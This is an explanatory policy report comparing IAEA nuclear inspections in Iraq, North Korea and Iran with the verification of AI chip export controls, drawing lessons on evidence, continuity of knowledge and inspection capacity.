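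To fine a company, BIS needs evidence that ties it to particular goods and a particular breach, such as serial numbers, shipping records, payments, messages or a witness. The 72 chips that Gigabyte traced from Shanghai to a Malaysian customer are a tiny fraction of any national estimate, but they are a better basis for starting a prosecution than an estimate that 50,000 are missing. To put a company on the Entity List, BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company threatens American interests. BIS could rely on satellite images and informants if the evidence from both was consistent, but it should give the company a chance to answer with records or an inspection, if the host government allows either.

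## Nuclear inspectors shut out of Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Nobody has been able to check the estimates of China's hidden chips against a full count. Outsiders have made similar estimates of secret nuclear programmes, and in some cases they later learned how wrong those estimates were.

Nuclear inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them, and must declare its nuclear material and let the IAEA measure it. Much of the inspectors' work concerns enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90%. Most countries that enrich uranium do it by spinning the uranium as a gas in centrifuges,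 linked in groups called cascades.

### Iraq: a programme missed, then one imagined

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites about twice a year and found nothing wrong. During that time Iraq was secretly trying to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the research centre they were visiting. Its main method used large electromagnets, an approach the United States had given up decades earlier. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of the effort, and Iraq came close to a weapon despite the inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that the early inspection system focused on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones.

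The programme came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War. In April 1991 the UN Security Council made inspections a condition of the ceasefire and kept a trade embargo in place until Iraq complied. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice and destroy what they found, but Iraq still hid equipment. That June, soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors photographing trucks loaded with enrichment equipment, and Iraq admitted to the programme a few days later. Only in 1995, four years into the inspections and after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, did Iraq also admit to a plan to build a bomb from reactor fuel that the IAEA had been counting before the war.

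By 1998 the IAEA saw no sign that Iraq could still make useful amounts of weapons material. Iraq stopped cooperating that year, and the inspectors left in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country. Soon afterwards, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's leaders, an episode that any government can cite if it wants to keep inspectors out.

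Iraq then had no weapons inspections for almost four years. In October 2002 most American intelligence agencies judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had tried to buy aluminium tubes that might have been meant for centrifuges. Iraq, threatened with invasion, let inspectors return in November. By 7 March 2003 the IAEA had made more than 200 inspections at about 140 sites. It had found no evidence of a revived programme and thought the tubes were probably for rockets. The United States and its allies invaded two weeks later. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that could then search the whole country, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

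The first mistake probably contributed to the second. Analysts who had missed a large programme once were inclined to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. Iraq also struggled to prove them wrong, because in 1991 it had secretly destroyed many of its other banned weapons without inspectors present and could not fully document the destruction. A reversed burden of proof can fail in the same way for chips. A company that once diverted some, and has since stopped, may have no records that would clear it. However, BIS can later release a shipment it wrongly held back, whereas the United States could not undo its invasion of Iraq.

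### North Korea: a plant that visitors were invited to see

North Korea let inspectors in from 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium, the other main bomb material, only once and had obtained about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples suggested that it had done so several times. It refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites where they might have found out which was true. A deal in 1994 kept inspectors at the main nuclear complex, Yongbyon, until North Korea expelled them in December 2002. Another deal brought them back in 2007, and North Korea expelled them again in April 2009.

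In November 2010 North Korea invited Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and two Stanford colleagues to Yongbyon. They saw a modern hall that their hosts said held 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades. American officials had long suspected that North Korea was enriching uranium, and Yongbyon was among the places they watched most closely by satellite, but outsiders had not recognised this plant. North Korea had apparently equipped the plant within 19 months of expelling the inspectors, so it had probably developed the centrifuges elsewhere first.

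Analysts did much better with the next plant, at Yongbyon. CSIS dates the start of construction to mid-December 2024, and in June 2025 the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said that the new building resembled a known enrichment site at Kangson. Benin Web TV's *Corée du Nord : l’AIEA identifie une deuxième installation d’enrichissement d’uranium à Yongbyon* reports that North Korea then connected the building to the electricity supply and added backup generators and six cooling units. Analysts look for much the same signs at data centres. In June 2026, state media confirmed the plant's purpose by publishing photographs of Kim Jong Un among the centrifuges. The IAEA matched the photographs to satellite images taken during construction, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*.

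The analysts now knew what a North Korean enrichment plant looked like, but both times they learned what was inside because North Korea wanted to show it off. A government hiding smuggled chips would not want to show them.

Even the photographs do not reveal the plant's output. The IAEA thinks the building could hold up to 28 cascades, but according to Financial News (2026) it could not confirm the number of centrifuges, their performance or how much they run. Hecker estimated that the 2010 plant could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year. If the new cascades performed like the old ones, 28 of them could make

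40 × 28 / 6 ≈ 187 kg a year.

If North Korea filled only half the building and ran the machines half the time, the figure would be about 47 kg. By the IAEA's yardstick of 25 kg of uranium-235 per weapon, the range is from one or two weapons a year to six or seven. Better centrifuges would raise that range.

### Iran: from partial access to almost none

IAEA inspectors lost access in Iran in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. It also stopped following a rule that required it to report new nuclear facilities as soon as it decided to build them. Inspectors could still measure uranium at declared sites but could no longer visit the workshops that made centrifuges.

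The change in reporting soon mattered. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that on 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and they never went. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

The United States joined the attack on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. An agreement signed in Cairo in September let inspectors back into many of the undamaged sites, but Iran cancelled it on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board demanded more information about Iran's uranium. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported Grossi's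 assurance in June that inspections would go ahead after the two sides signed a memorandum on ending the war. By mid-November inspectors had still visited only the Bushehr power plant.

The IAEA can observe some activity in Iran from outside, but nobody has yet been able to check these observations on the ground. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels on 6 February, and Iran refused the same day. In October Grossi said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

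Iran says it cannot safely admit inspectors to places that may be bombed again. On 29 November its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under threat while refusing to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026). Iran has also accused the agency of helping the attackers, which Grossi "vigorously" rejects (Massoud, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran but barred from*, 2025). Whether or not the accusation is true, a precise list of where a country keeps its uranium would help an enemy air force. The safety objection does not excuse the missing reports, since Iran could account for its uranium in writing without admitting anyone.

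### Why a gap in monitoring lasts

Inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken record of where nuclear material is and what has happened to it. They maintain this record with measurements, seals, cameras and repeated visits, so each visit only has to account for changes since the last one.

The IAEA had such a record for Iran's most sensitive uranium until June 2025. It put the stock enriched to as much as 60% at 440.9 kg, of which it had verified 432.9 kg and estimated the rest from operating records. At 60%, the stock would contain

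440.9 × 0.60 ≈ 265 kg

of uranium-235, enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further.

If Iran readmitted inspectors and showed them 300 kg of enriched uranium, saying that the other 140.9 kg was under a collapsed tunnel, they could weigh the 300 kg and check its enrichment. But until somebody dug out the tunnel, they could not tell whether the rest, enough for about three weapons, was still there or Iran had moved it. Even complete records for the missing months would not be independent evidence, because Iran would have written them itself.

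The older gap makes this one worse because Iran may have built centrifuges since 2021 that the IAEA has never counted. Uranium enriched to 60% has already had most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade, so a small hidden plant could do the rest. Inspectors could narrow the range of possibilities by interviewing staff, comparing purchases of raw materials with production, and testing equipment for wear, but they would be looking for signs of machines that Iran might have put somewhere else.

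After a gap in inspections, an auditor could still recognise a particular chip by its serial number and secret key, whereas one cylinder of uranium gas can stand in for another of the same composition. If all 10,000 chips licensed for a data centre were still there after two years, the auditor could be fairly confident that nobody had sold them, but would not know what they had been used for. The owner could have trained a military model in the first year, copied it elsewhere and deleted the logs, and counting the chips would neither detect the model nor recover it.

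### What sanctions and force obtained

A government that accepts inspections in return for trade has to believe that the trade will last. The Security Council first imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, after the IAEA's board reported the country for failing to cooperate. Sanctions helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted wider inspections and a 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later raised its enrichment to 60% and cut back inspections.

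The IAEA board reported Iran to the UN Security Council again in September 2026, by 23 votes to 3. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new measures there. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the effort "an exercise in futility", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) also describes action by the council as unlikely. The UN sanctions suspended in 2015 had already returned in 2025, so the council had fewer penalties left to threaten.

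North Korea has been under UN sanctions since its first nuclear test in 2006. The sanctions have made its nuclear programme more expensive and added to the hardship of its people, but inspectors have not returned since 2009. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Unveils New Enrichment Facility* cites an outside estimate of about 60 warheads. Russia weakened enforcement in 2024 by vetoing the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The embargo on Iraq did help inspectors disarm the country, but it caused terrible suffering among civilians.

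Military force has had the most mixed results. Iraq's defeat in 1991 led to the most intrusive inspections of the three cases, although the coalition had gone to war over Kuwait. The 1998 bombing ended inspections that Iraq was already obstructing. The threat of invasion brought inspectors back in 2002, but the invasion ended their work as they were reaching the correct conclusion. The 2025 attacks on Iran destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants, but the IAEA lost track of the uranium.

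Chinese regulators admitted accounting inspectors because cooperating would prevent a threatened ban on Chinese companies in American markets. Iran has already been bombed and sanctioned, and cooperating now might help an enemy choose its next targets. In the simple model used for the accounting dispute, the attacks made admitting inspectors more harmful to Iran, and the vetoes made further punishment for refusing less likely. BIS has a milder version of this problem with companies it has already cut off.

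### Which nuclear methods suit chips

The physical differences between uranium and chips help the auditor in some ways and hurt in others:

| | Enriched uranium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | Tiny particles can remain for years after somebody removes the material | An emptied server room has no comparable residue |
| Identity | One batch can replace a similar one | Each chip has a serial number, and many have a secret key |
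| Amount that matters | 25 kg of uranium-235 may be enough for a weapon | Anything from hundreds to many thousands, depending on the use |
| Ageing | It stays usable for longer than any government will last | Newer chips overtake it within a few years |
| Trade | Few legal buyers | Many legal buyers and resellers |
| Source | Iran and North Korea enrich their own | A few foreign companies make the best ones |

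The IAEA spent years investigating uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared, and Iran's failure to explain them led to the finding of non-compliance in June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Removed chips leave no such traces, which is a serious loss for an auditor who reaches a data centre a week after they have gone and has no similar test.

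Hidden chips matter less as they age. H100s that disappeared in 2024 will be a small part of China's computing power in a few years, while uranium hidden that year could still go into a bomb decades later. Chip auditors can therefore recover from an old failure if they stop new ones. The exception is a model trained on the missing chips, because its owner can move it to newer hardware.

Baker is fairly optimistic about applying nuclear verification methods to AI. He finds no known major failure in the strongest versions of three kinds of nuclear verification: inspections under the Additional Protocol, US-Russian arms treaties, and the sensor network that detects nuclear tests. He argues that, with preparation, checking the chips used to train large AI models would be no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes ways to inspect chips without exposing their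 owners' secrets.

Baker's record of success is limited evidence here because it counts only failures that somebody discovered and comes mostly from countries that accepted strong inspections. Iran abandoned the Additional Protocol, and North Korea never adopted it. Baker writes about treaties that governments join voluntarily, whereas an American export auditor would check whether a Chinese company had obeyed an American licence. China has made no promise comparable to Iran's under the NPT.

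Baker also notes that each of the strongest systems replaced a weaker one. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before their more sensitive long-range ones. China might likewise let inspectors count chips at a few commercial data centres long before it let them into a chip factory.

Checks on AI chips are unlikely to fail for lack of inspectors. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* reports that the agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field last year at over 1,400 facilities, or about ten days at each. At that rate, inspecting China's 250 or so AI data centres would take 2,500 days a year. Thirteen inspectors could do this if each spent 200 days in the field, though a large data centre might take longer.

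Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI versions of 24 IAEA tools. She rates a complete list of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the inventories that nuclear sites must submit, as hard to achieve soon, because no international body has the power to demand it. That is right for a worldwide system, but an exporting government could ask for such a list before it approves the next delivery, as BIS did when its Validated End-User programme still covered data centres. It has this leverage only because so few companies make the best chips, and it has none over the chips that SMIC makes.

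Krawec is most confident about a public database of news, company announcements, patents and shipping records, because nobody needs permission to build one. In the IAEA's version, software collects new material twice a day and analysts check it. The database is valuable because analysts can compare it with what governments declare and what inspectors measure. In a country that refuses inspection, auditors would have to rely more on the database alone.
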